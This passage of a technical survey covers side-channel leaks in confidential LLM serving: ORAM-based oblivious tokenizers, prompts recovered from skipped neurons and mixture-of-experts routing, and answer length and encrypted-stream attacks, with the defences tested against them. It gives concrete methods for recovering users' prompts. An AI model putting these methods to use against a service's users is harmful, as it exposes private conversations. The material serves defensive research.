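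Periodically shuffling the detokenizer's table would invalidate what the observer had learned, but relearning it took only 250 queries, or about six minutes. Preventing two programs from sharing a core would block this observer, but would reduce performance by 25% to 35%, according to Weiss and colleagues. It would not stop a malicious host, which may see more. Each entry in llama.cpp's detokenizer table takes 40 bytes and a cache line holds 64, so Hornetz and colleagues expect that a trace of cache lines could identify the exact token under ideal conditions, though they did not test this.

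### An oblivious map for the vocabulary

Hornetz and colleagues protected the tokenizer by replacing its hash map with an existing open-source oblivious map based on ORAM and storing Llama 3.2's whole vocabulary in it.

The map needs keys of a fixed size, and the longest token takes 128 bytes. Smaller keys save memory but exclude long tokens, which the tokenizer then has to build from shorter pieces. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens, but these make up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. A limit of 8 bytes misses about 10%.

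The oblivious map took 52 to 369 times as long as an ordinary one, depending on the key size. The slowdown was greater for small keys because the tokenizer needs more lookups and merges for them.

### Is that slowdown acceptable?

Hornetz and colleagues call the overhead acceptable, while Lee and colleagues call the same figures prohibitive. They disagree because they have different servers in mind.

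Hornetz and colleagues timed the map on its own and found that a lookup still took only microseconds per token. The model takes much longer than that to process a short prompt, especially when it runs on a CPU, as it did on their test server. For long prompts, they suggest that private set intersection, another cryptographic technique, might be more efficient, but they leave this to future work.

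Lee and colleagues measured a complete tokenizer feeding an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The GPU can prefill about 25,000 tokens per second with Llama-3.1-8B, or one every 40 microseconds. The tokenizer makes 15.5 lookups per token on average, so each lookup can take at most about 2.6 microseconds for the tokenizer to keep up. With a tree ORAM, the tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower than without protection. Tokenization normally takes 3% to 10% of the time to first token, but the slowdown raised that time to 3.1 times its unprotected value on average and 5.1 times in the worst case.

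Serving several users at once makes the problem worse, because a tree ORAM rearranges its contents at every access and so must handle requests one at a time. With prompts of 4,000 words, a server using the map design from TDXRay completed about 0.85 requests per second regardless of how many arrived, compared with 4.45 for an unprotected server. The map may therefore suit one person asking short questions of a model on a CPU, but it would waste most of the capacity of an expensive GPU shared by many people.

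The other methods for embedding tables are no better suited to tokenizers. Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge tables together hold about 408,000 entries. At 16 bytes each, a linear scan would read 6.5 MB per lookup and about 100 MB per token. To keep pace with the GPU, a server's CPU would have to read 2.5 terabytes per second from memory, far more than it can. Deep hash embedding only approximates a table, whereas a tokenizer has to return exact numbers. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its accesses, but an earlier version of the paper by Lee and colleagues reports that this made the tokenizer 276 times slower. GPUs are efficient when many threads follow the same path, but different words need different merges.

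### Square-root ORAM

OTRO, which Lee and colleagues first published in June 2026, is based on square-root ORAM. This older design reads only one place in its main store for each request, while a tree ORAM reads a whole path. The main store holds $N$ real entries and about $\sqrt{N}$ dummies in a secret random order. A small stash starts out empty. For each request, the program does the following:

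1. It scans the whole stash for the wanted entry.
2. If the entry is not there, the program reads the entry's slot in the main store. If it is there, the program reads the slot of an unused dummy instead.
3. It puts the entry in the stash.

Suppose a prompt needs the same merge rule twice. The first time, the program might find the rule in slot 310. The second time, it finds the rule in the stash and reads a dummy, perhaps in slot 95. The observer sees reads from two random slots, just as if the prompt had needed two different rules. Because the program never reads the same slot twice, the reads don't reveal repetition in the text.

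After $\sqrt{N}$ requests, the stash is full and the dummies may have run out. The program then has to reshuffle everything with a sorting network, which takes on the order of $N\log^2 N$ steps.

For Llama 3.1, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 639. At 15.5 lookups per token, the program would have to rebuild the store every 41 tokens or so. In tests, this made the tokenizer 114 times slower. Without the rebuilds, it was only 3.6 times slower and added 18% to the time to first token.

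### How OTRO hides the rebuilds

A tokenizer's tables do not change while the model is running. This means that several copies can serve requests in turn, and a copy can be rebuilt without having to save any new data. OTRO uses this as follows:

1. It combines the vocabulary and merge tables into one, so an observer cannot tell which table a lookup needs. The combined table has buckets of 16 entries, and each lookup reads a whole bucket.
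2. It computes the bucket's position from the text and a secret key, using only processor registers. There is no position map in memory to protect.
3. It keeps a pool of identical copies, each in its own secret order. One copy serves a fixed number of lookups, then the next takes over while the first rebuilds in the background. The switch depends only on how many lookups there have been.
4. It enlarges the stash from 639 entries to 16,000 for Llama, so that each copy lasts for about 1,000 tokens. Scanning the larger stash takes about 2 microseconds.
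5. It divides the prompt into chunks. While the GPU prefills one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and rebuilds used copies. The GPU keeps the earlier chunks in its KV cache, so the model's state is the same as if the whole prompt had arrived at once.
6. At the end of each prompt, it adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600, which hides the exact number of real ones.

With the overlap in step 5, a prompt of 100,000 words needs 29 copies of Llama's table to avoid waiting for a rebuild, rather than 111.

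The detokenizer is easier to protect because it needs only one lookup every few tens of milliseconds. OTRO uses an ordinary tree ORAM for these lookups and pads every piece of text to the length of the longest, so the size of an entry reveals nothing. The time between tokens stayed within about 2% of the unprotected value.

### The delay before the first token

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO with four models on a TDX machine with an H100. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the time to first token at 2,000 words was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection. At 100,000 words, it was 2.4% shorter than without protection for Llama and Qwen and 4.1% shorter for Gemma-3-12B.

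OTRO slows short prompts the most because the GPU must wait for the first chunk. The delay is still small in absolute terms, at roughly 260 milliseconds for 2,000 words. On long prompts, OTRO is faster than the unprotected server because that server tokenizes the whole prompt before the GPU starts. An unprotected tokenizer that also worked in chunks would probably be a little faster than OTRO.

The method failed for Gemma-4B, the smaller version of Gemma 3. Its time to first token stayed at 1.4 to 1.9 times the unprotected value for prompts longer than 16,000 words. OTRO can hide the rebuilds only if the CPU restores copies at least as fast as the prompt uses them up:

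$$\frac{K}{T_{\text{rebuild}}} \ge \frac{\tau P}{s}$$

Here $K$ is the number of rebuilding threads, $T_{\text{rebuild}}$ the time one rebuild takes, $\tau$ the number of lookups per token, $P$ the number of tokens the GPU prefills per second, and $s$ the number of lookups each copy serves. For Llama, the CPU can rebuild 28.0 copies per second, more than the 24.2 that the prompt uses up. Gemma-4B is small and prefills quickly, so its prompt uses up 48.1 copies per second. The CPU can rebuild only 13.6 per second, because Gemma's tables have almost twice as many entries as Llama's. Protecting the tokenizer is therefore hardest when the model is small and its vocabulary is large.

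By the same figures, Gemma-12B should also narrowly fail, since it uses 16.6 copies per second and the CPU again rebuilds only 13.6. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count it as passing. The CPU probably keeps up because prefill slows as the prompt gets longer. The 100,000-word prompt used about 115 copies' worth of lookups in 11 seconds, or roughly 10 per second.

With OTRO, Llama's throughput stayed within about 2% of the unprotected server's when many requests arrived at once. When the server was saturated, the slowest 1% of requests waited 3% to 4% longer for their first token. At the lightest load tested, with 4,000-word prompts, they waited 28% longer, or about half a second.

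The pool takes 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, and somewhat more during rebuilds, whereas a tree ORAM with the same addressing method needs about 0.1 GB or less. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The earlier version reported less than 0.5 GB of extra memory and at most 4.5% more time to first token.

### What the number of lookups reveals

OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads, but the host can still count the lookups. To measure how much the count reveals, Lee and colleagues imagined an observer who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 taken from real conversations, all equally likely. Identifying it takes $\log_2 20{,}000 = 14.29$ bits. They also assumed that the observer knows the prompt's exact length in bytes. The last column below converts the remaining uncertainty, $H$ bits, into a number of equally likely prompts, $2^H$.

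| What the observer sees | Bits leaked | Bits left | Equivalent number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every table access, with no ORAM | 14.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Exact length and padded number of lookups | 8.76 | 5.53 | 46 |
| Exact length only | 8.75 | 5.54 | 47 |

An ORAM without padding therefore leaves the observer with about three candidates. Length almost determines the number of lookups, which is about 3.2 per byte plus 11, or about 651 for a 200-byte prompt. But if one 200-byte prompt needs 645 lookups and another needs 660, the observer can use the exact count to tell them apart. Across all the prompts, these small differences reveal 3.94 bits beyond what the length reveals. Rounding the count up to a multiple of 1,600 reduces this to 0.01 bits.

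The padding adds at most 92 milliseconds of dummy lookups per prompt, and most of that time overlaps with prefill. Rounding to multiples of 16,000 would take up to 916 milliseconds and reduce the leak very little, because nearly all of what remains comes from the length.

That leak is worse for long prompts, since fewer of them have exactly the same length. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length alone leaves less than 1.1 bits of uncertainty, or about two candidates. Bucketing the length of each request would help, and Lee and colleagues suggest it as a separate measure. Their figures depend on the observer's list of possible prompts. An observer without a list could not turn a length into a text, and one with a list of millions would usually be left with more candidates.

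### What OTRO leaves exposed

OTRO protects the table lookups but does not make the rest of the tokenizer oblivious. The merge loop still uses an ordinary buffer for the current word's symbols, and accesses to that buffer can reveal the word's length and how many tokens it becomes. Lee and colleagues argue that the input's length already reveals this information.

That holds for a single word, but the length of a whole prompt does not reveal the lengths of its words. "Am I being sued?" and "Is it malignant?" both take 16 bytes, but the first has words of 2, 1, 5 and 4 letters and the second 2, 2 and 9. If the host can tell where each word ends, it could use the sequence of word lengths to narrow down the prompt much further than the total length allows. The 8.76 bits in the table do not include this extra information.

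OTRO's lookup still contains one secret-dependent branch, which it uses to compare the entries in a bucket with the target entry. Lee and colleagues say that an observer of cache lines cannot see the difference, but one who monitors the processor's branch predictor might. Replacing the branch with a conditional move would fix this. OTRO also does not hide the total processing time or any variation in how long individual instructions take.

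The merge loop is harder to fix. Lee and colleagues suggest a fixed-size buffer that the program updates in the same way whether or not it merges anything, but they have not built it. Such a loop would have to do the maximum work for every word. A 16-byte word starts with 15 neighbouring pairs, and each merge creates at most two new ones, so it can need up to 42 merge-table lookups. Llama's tokenizer now averages about 18 lookups per word. Padding every word to 16 bytes would therefore more than double the number of lookups, and longer words would still be distinguishable unless they had their own size buckets.

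## Can a model that activates only some of its weights hide which ones it uses?

Most of a language model's weights are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Many systems save time by skipping some of these weights. Skipping works only because the token determines which weights matter, so the access pattern also depends on the token.

A feed-forward layer first computes a number $a_j$, the activation, for each of its $m$ neurons. It then adds up the neurons' output weights $w_j$, each a vector, in proportion to those numbers:

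$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, w_j$$

If $a_j$ is zero, the program can skip reading $w_j$ and still get the same $y$. ReLU often makes $a_j$ zero. In the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues profiled, the average neuron was active for 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens.

A mixture of experts skips weights in larger units. A small router scores all $E$ experts for each token, and only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, runs 6 of 64 in each layer.

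A deterministic oblivious program has to read every weight that any input with the same public parameters might need, which generally means all of them. A program that uses an ORAM could read fewer, but it would have to pad the number of reads to a public maximum.

### Prompts recovered from skipped neurons

In August 2026, Jo and colleagues tested what a malicious host can learn from which neurons a model skips. They ran PowerInfer, a serving framework that skips inactive neurons, on the CPU of an Intel TDX machine. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron's output weights fill 8 kilobytes, or two memory pages. A host that sees only page numbers can therefore tell whether the program used the neuron, but not how large its activation was.

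Each neuron's on/off state gives one bit, and 15 bits are enough in principle to distinguish 32,000 tokens. Jo and colleagues monitored up to 100 neurons in the first layer, where activations still depend mostly on the token itself rather than its context. They picked neurons whose combined on/off pattern varied as much as possible between tokens. When several tokens matched a pattern, the researchers used the model's predictions to choose the most likely one given the text recovered so far.

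They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 neurons monitored, prompts and answers both scored above 0.95 for all five models and all five datasets. Those neurons made up less than 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons, and monitoring them slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. With fewer neurons, some errors were plausible substitutes that a reader would not notice. In one prompt "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and in another November became September.

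The result assumes that the host has a copy of the model's weights, which is realistic for open models. Private fine-tuning gave little protection. When Jo and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the host did not know, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98 with 200 monitored neurons. The fifth, OPT-6.7B, scored 0.91 with 400 monitored neurons.

Jo and colleagues also assumed that the service already hid its embedding lookups, for instance with deep hash embedding. So an oblivious embedding layer is not enough if the next layer skips neurons.

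### Defences for skipped neurons

The simplest defence is to stop skipping, which gives up a speedup of as much as 2 times. Jo and colleagues discuss four others but did not test most of them:

- **Random placement.** The service shuffles the neurons within the model file and encrypts the file, so the host cannot tell which page belongs to which neuron. Encryption alone would leave the layout unchanged. As with a tokenizer's random hash, a host that can send its own prompts could still learn the layout.
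- **Private weights.** A host that does not know the model may still be able to identify it as a variant of a public one, or learn its behaviour through queries.
- **Running on a GPU.** This hides the reads if the GPU's memory is really invisible to the host. However, many systems deliberately leave sparse work to the CPU because it is more efficient there.
- **Oblivious RAM.** Jo and colleagues call this more principled but more expensive.

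In a test of a partial move to the GPU, the host could see only the less active half of the neurons. Three models still scored 1.0 with 50 monitored neurons, and Nemotron-3-8B scored 0.90 with 400. OPT-6.7B's score fell to 0.03 because its most informative neurons were also its most active ones and had moved to the GPU. Whether this defence works therefore depends on the model.

A rough count suggests that using ORAM to skip inactive neurons would take more memory traffic than computing every neuron. OPT-6.7B has 16,384 neurons in its first layer. If 1.48% are active, a token needs about 240 of them. A tree ORAM with 14 levels and four slots per bucket reads 56 neurons' weights and writes 56 back for each active neuron, or about 27,000 reads and writes per token. A square-root ORAM would have to scan a stash of 128 neurons 240 times, or about 31,000 reads. An ordinary dense layer, which is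 already oblivious, reads each of the 16,384 neurons once.

### What the choice of experts reveals

Although each expert contains many neurons, the number of possible combinations suggests that the choice of experts does not reveal much less than the choice of neurons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are $\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$ ways to choose them, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits. For comparison, identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

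Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how much of the text the choices reveal in practice. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text in pieces of 32 tokens, and recorded which experts each token used in every layer. They then trained two decoders to reverse the process:

- A small network that looked at one token's experts at a time named the right token in 63.1% of cases.
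- A transformer that looked at the experts of all 32 tokens together was right in 91.2% of cases. The right token was among its ten best guesses in 94.8%.

The second decoder does better because it can use the surrounding text to resolve doubtful cases. Nuriyev and Kulp tested both on text outside the training data.

The experiment assumes that the observer already knows the routing for every token in all 24 layers. It measures how much the routing reveals, not how easily an observer could obtain it. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with fewer layers, check whether a decoder trained on one model works on another, or systematically test longer texts. When they replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, accuracy fell, but the decoder still recovered some of the text.

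They conclude that services should protect records of which experts a model uses as carefully as the text. A service that logs these choices to balance load across its machines is in effect storing its users' prompts.

### What ordinary hardware exposes

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined whether another program on the same machine could observe the routing. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on an AMD processor and on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, neither in a TEE.

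In the prefill phase of generation, the program groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another, so an observer learns how many tokens each expert processed, called its load. In the decode phase, the program handles one token at a time, so the observer learns which experts processed each token.

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between measured and true loads | 0.901 | 0.993 |
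| Experts identified correctly during decode | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Patient's illness identified from the prompt, out of 116 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the answer recovered | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The illness figures come from short health records that followed known templates, so almost nothing varied except the private details. For short free-form prompts, even the exact loads revealed the illness only 56.5% of the time, though guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The answer decoder's accuracy also depended on its training text. On answers to general writing tasks, a decoder trained on similar answers recovered 93.6% of the tokens, while one trained on medical answers recovered 67.8%.

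Other work on the machine made the experts harder to identify. With three more copies of the model running, accuracy fell to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU. Models with few experts also revealed less. For a small model with four experts per layer, the loads identified the illness in 9.5% of short free-form prompts. For this reason, Ding and colleagues suggest training more general experts, but they expect some loss of quality.

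The GPU measurements required either access to the GPU's performance counters or a second program running on the GPU at the same time. Hunt and colleagues had said that a confidential GPU must rule out both, so these results do not show that the host of such a GPU can see which experts a model uses. But the host can still time kernels. If the software runs each expert as a separate kernel, the durations would probably reveal each expert's load. A grouped multiplication would hide the individual durations, but the total duration may still vary.

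Very large models spread their experts over many GPUs, so an observer of the traffic between GPUs can count the tokens sent to each one. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if each expert has its own device, activity on a device identifies the expert.

The experts also need to be the same size. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes a timing leak caused by the way Intel processors power down their matrix units. In a small test model with one 24-layer expert and one of 16 layers or fewer, the leak always revealed which expert had run. Most mixture-of-experts models use identically shaped experts, which removes this difference in depth.

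### Running every expert

The most direct way to hide the selection is to run all $E$ experts on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. The output stays the same and the access pattern becomes that of a dense layer, but the expert arithmetic grows by a factor of $E/k$. This factor is 8 for gpt-oss-20b, 15 for a Qwen model that uses 4 of 60 experts, and 32 for a model that uses 8 of 256.

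The time lost can be much less than that, because a GPU generating text often spends longer fetching weights than multiplying by them. A large batch needs most of the weights anyway. If the router chose experts uniformly at random, a batch of $B$ tokens would use on average a share of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}$$

of the experts. For 8 of 256 experts, this gives:

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used anyway | Extra weight reading if all experts run |
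|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32 times as much |
| 16 | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 64 | 87% | 1.15 times |
| 256 | over 99.9% | almost none |

An NVIDIA H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. With two-byte weights and a batch of 64 tokens, running every expert takes 64 operations per byte, so memory speed would still limit the running time. The expert layers might then take about 15% longer than if only the selected experts ran. Beyond about 300 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the slowdown grows with the batch until it approaches a factor of 32. Prefill would slow down most, since it processes thousands of tokens at once. These estimates are based on the chip's published speeds and ignore the extra energy used.

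Large batches can partly hide which experts a model uses, even if the service doesn't run every expert. With 64 tokens and uniform routing, 87% of the experts run, so the fact that a particular one ran reveals little. But their loads still differ. The average expert receives two tokens, while 13% receive none and 5% receive more than four.

Real routing is less even than this, and the unevenness depends on the subject of the text. In *CryptoMoE*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that two experts in one layer of DeepSeekMoE ran often for mathematics problems but not for other kinds of text. When a batch consists of one person's long prompt, the expert loads come from that prompt alone.

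### Fixed capacity and oblivious dispatch

A compromise is to give every expert exactly $t$ tokens, whatever the router decides. Sending the tokens to their experts, or dispatching them, must then be oblivious as well. A program could do this with sorting networks:

1. It writes down $k$ entries for each token, one for each expert the token needs, and adds $t$ dummy entries for every expert.
2. It sorts the entries by expert, with real entries before dummies.
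3. It goes through the sorted list, counts the entries for each expert, and uses conditional moves to mark all those after the $t$-th.
4. It sorts again to move the marked entries to the end. Each expert's $t$ entries are now at fixed positions.
5. After the experts have run, it sorts the results back into the order of the tokens.

The access pattern depends only on $B$, $k$, $E$ and $t$. Choosing $t$ is difficult because every token in the batch could need the same expert, so a program that must never drop a token needs $t = B$. Each expert then processes as many tokens as it would if the program ran every expert on every token, so the sorting doesn't reduce the experts' computation.

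A smaller capacity works most of the time. The figures below are for 64 tokens and 8 of 256 experts, again assuming uniform routing:

| Capacity per expert | Expert work, relative to normal | Entries dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the average load) | 1 times | 27% |
| 4 | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 14 | 7 times | any at all in fewer than one batch in a million |
| 64 | 32 times | none, for any input |

Larger batches need proportionally less spare capacity, because each expert's load is closer to the average. With 4,096 tokens, a capacity of about 1.6 times the average would almost never overflow. But these calculations fail when the routing is uneven, as it would be for a batch of mathematics problems, and the scheme has to hide that unevenness. If an expert overflows, the program can run an extra pass, which reveals to the host that the batch was unusual. Or it can drop the excess tokens, which changes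 the answer and lets one user's tokens displace another's.

Fixed capacity doesn't help at all when a model generates text for a single user. Each step processes only one token, which could be routed to any expert, so every expert must have room for it and must run.

### Hiding the routing under encryption

Inference on encrypted data also reveals which weights the model uses. The server's operator cannot read the encrypted tokens but can see which weights the server multiplies them by.

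CryptoMoE applies fixed capacity in this setting. The user and the server compute the model's output together, and each holds only a random-looking share of every intermediate value. For each expert, the protocol secretly ranks the tokens by the router's confidence, keeps the top $t$ and fills any empty places with dummies. Zhou and colleagues tested three models on eight sets of reasoning questions, with a capacity of twice the average load. Times are in minutes per token over a fast local network:

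| Model | Accuracy, nothing dropped | Excess dropped at random | Least confident dropped | Time, all experts | Time, CryptoMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 62.2% | 57.9% | 61.8% | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| OLMoE | 63.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| QWenMoE | 62.0% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 1.98 | 0.56 |

Choosing which tokens to drop recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for DeepSeekMoE and QWenMoE. The loss was greater when each expert had room for only the average load, and DeepSeekMoE then scored 59.8%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the method works less well on inputs of under 64 tokens, which load the experts very unevenly.

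CryptoMoE is about three times faster than running every expert, but it still takes 20 to 45 seconds per token. Most of that time goes to the cryptography rather than to hiding the routing. In DeepSeekMoE, dispatching tokens and collecting results took 18% of the time. The same idea would be much faster inside a TEE, where the program works on unencrypted values.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, hide the choice without dropping anything. Their protocol uses one expert per token and first builds that expert's weights from all the others:

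$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{E} t_i\, W_i$$

Here $t_i$ is an encrypted 1 for the chosen expert and an encrypted 0 for the rest. The server reads every expert's weights and obtains an encrypted copy of the chosen one without learning which it is. It then runs only that copy. Shen and colleagues report speedups of 1.3 to 3.8 times over earlier protocols.

This is a linear scan whose entries are whole experts. It helps under encryption because the server can select an expert on its own, whereas running one requires several exchanges with the user. Inside a TEE, it would save little for a single token, since selecting a weight takes about as much work as multiplying by it.

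Encrypting the tokens alone does not hide which experts process them. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system that sends encrypted expert computations for a 15-billion-parameter genome model to outside servers. The servers cannot read the data but could still learn from the routing, so the system pads the work in each layer. The padding reduced what the routing revealed to almost nothing.

### TENNOR's oblivious neuron selection

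TENNOR, a system by Qu and colleagues, selects individual neurons obliviously. It trains networks with a very wide output layer, such as one that assigns Wikipedia articles to 325,056 categories and has one output neuron per category. It runs on the CPU of a TDX machine and computes only the neurons likely to have large activations for each input.

To find them, TENNOR uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. Each hash function takes a fixed random sample of a vector's entries and returns the position of the largest. On the Wikipedia data, five of these results together form the bucket's address. A neuron is likely to be in the input's bucket if the sampled entries rank similarly in its weights and in the input. To catch near misses, TENNOR also checks the buckets it gets by substituting the second- or third-largest entry in up to three of the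 five results, which makes 131 buckets in total for every input.

Fetching those buckets directly would reveal the input's hash. TENNOR instead goes through all the buckets and finds the inputs that need each one:

1. It writes the bucket requests of all the inputs in a batch into an array of fixed size.
2. It uses oblivious sorting to turn the array into a hash table, so that it can look up requests by bucket.
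3. It scans the whole layer, bucket by bucket. For each bucket, it reads a fixed number of entries in the hash table and uses conditional selection to copy the neurons into the requests that match. Every bucket has the same size, padded with dummies.
4. It sorts the requests back into their original order and computes the activations, including those of the dummies.
5. After computing the weight updates, it merges those for the same neuron and writes them back with a second scan.

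The hash table is secure only if the program looks up each key at most once, and a single scan of the buckets guarantees this. If too many neurons fall into one bucket, TENNOR sets the excess aside until it next rebuilds the table. Like an expert with fixed capacity, TENNOR drops some work to keep the sizes public.

Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with an existing sparse training system that stored its neurons in a Path ORAM. These are the times for one batch of 32 training examples:

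| Dataset | Output neurons | Path ORAM | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 s | 248 s |
| Amazon-Sub | 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 s | 696 s |
| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 s | 1,578 s |

TENNOR was 13 to 470 times faster than the ORAM version. Part of the gain comes from using more threads, because the ORAM ran on only one. But the ORAM version was not doubly oblivious, and making it so would have slowed it further.

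Even so, 1,578 seconds is 26 minutes for 32 examples. At that rate, one pass through the Wiki-325K training data would take nearly three years. Computing the whole layer is oblivious without any hashing and would probably be far faster. On Wiki-325K, the optional front end that hides which input features are non-zero performs about 6.6 billion multiplications per batch in at most about one second. A dense output layer would need about 1.3 billion multiplications to compute its activations, and perhaps 4 billion for a complete training step. At a similar speed, that step would take about a second per batch, though this is only an estimate.

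TENNOR does fewer multiplications, but it spends almost all its time fetching neurons, mostly on the sorting in steps 2 and 4. Its memory use also grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 64 for Wiki-325K did not fit in the test machine's 352 GB.

TENNOR's guarantee does not cover timing or power. Qu and colleagues did not build a version for inference. Such a version could omit the merging and the second scan, but it would still have to sort the requests before and after the first scan.

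## Can the length and pace of a generated answer be hidden?

Fixed-capacity experts and oblivious neuron selection can hide which weights a model uses for a token, but not how many tokens it generates or how fast. The number and speed both depend on the text, whereas an image classifier runs the same layers once for every picture.

### Why an answer has no fixed length

Generation ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. If $e_i$ is the probability that this happens at step $i$ given the text so far, the answer ends at step $n$ with probability

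$$P(N=n) = e_n \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1-e_i).$$

$e_i$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and may be close to one after a complete answer. A service can set a maximum length, but the architecture does not fix the actual length. Services usually sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths.

The time taken to generate an answer closely follows its length. If the first token takes $T_1$ and each later one takes $t$, an answer of $n$ tokens takes about $T_1 + (n-1)t$. At 20 milliseconds per token, an answer that continues for 8 seconds after its first token has about 400 tokens. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the pace but not the total time.

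### What the number of tokens reveals

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed in *Time Will Tell* that the token count alone can reveal sensitive facts. They first tested translation. Tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others, so the number of bytes per token is a clue to the target language. An eavesdropper can estimate bytes per token from the size of the encrypted answer and the time the answer took. The researchers combined this estimate with the ratio of output length to input length, and compared both with profiles built from 1,000 translations into each language.

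Fifty translations from English by the same user were enough to identify the target language from among nine to twelve, with an average precision of 76% to 83% depending on the model. Chinese and Russian were always identified correctly, while the Romance languages were often confused with one another. These results used only timing and message sizes, measured between computers in Ohio and Oregon. Knowing the exact token counts hardly improved them.

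The second test had models sort a text into one of two classes and explain the choice. Explanations for one class tended to be longer. For Gemma2-9B, predicting the class from the token count was correct 63% to 67% of the time on average over 12 tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the examples in the prompt also had longer explanations for that class. With such examples, timing OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet identified the class correctly 74.7% of the time.

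The attack on GPT-4o was harder because the service's speed kept changing. On the researchers' own machines, which handled one request at a time, the correlation between token count and generation time was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o it was 0.37, so they had to keep sending requests of their own to measure the current speed.

Asking the model for a fixed length is not a reliable defence. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation", their attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma2-9B. Delaying every translation to match the language with the most tokens increased average translation time by 93% for one model and about 13% for the other two.

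### Topics inferred from encrypted streams

Streaming reveals the answer's structure as well as its length. The encryption that web services use adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so if each message carries one token, its size reveals the token's length in characters. In 2024, Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky used these sizes to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

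*Whisper Leak*, which two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, then tested them on wordings that were not in the training data.

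The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the paper puts random guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Google's models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's 71% to 78%. Message sizes were usually a stronger clue than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

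A surveillance agency would be looking for a rare topic, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce more false matches than true ones. *Whisper Leak* projects that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, then for 17 models the classifier would still find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

The test was probably too small to support that projection. For several models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that figure. If the test set was that small, finding no false alarms does not show that the true rate is far below one in 10,000, as the projection requires. The paper advises a conservative interpretation. It tested only single questions, and its authors expect longer conversations to reveal more.

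### What padding and batching changed

*Whisper Leak* tested three defences. Random padding adds a string of random length to each message. Batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes dummy messages with the real ones. The summary results are for GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Host | Score without | Score with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | larger messages |
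| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | text arrives in bursts |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Packet injection lowered the classifier's score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when it used only packet sizes. The researchers believe random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remains high.

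Random padding is weak because it averages out over many tokens. Suppose a service adds a random 0 to 48 bytes to each of 400 tokens. The padding totals 9,600 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of about 280. If the text itself is roughly 1,800 bytes, an observer who subtracts the average padding from the total can estimate the text's size to within about 16%.

Cloudflare adopted random padding in 2024, after the token-length attack. OpenAI followed in August 2025 and Microsoft in October, after researchers warned them of the attack in *Whisper Leak*. xAI and Mistral also deployed fixes that year, while other providers declined or did not reply. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching have made the original token-length attack ineffective.

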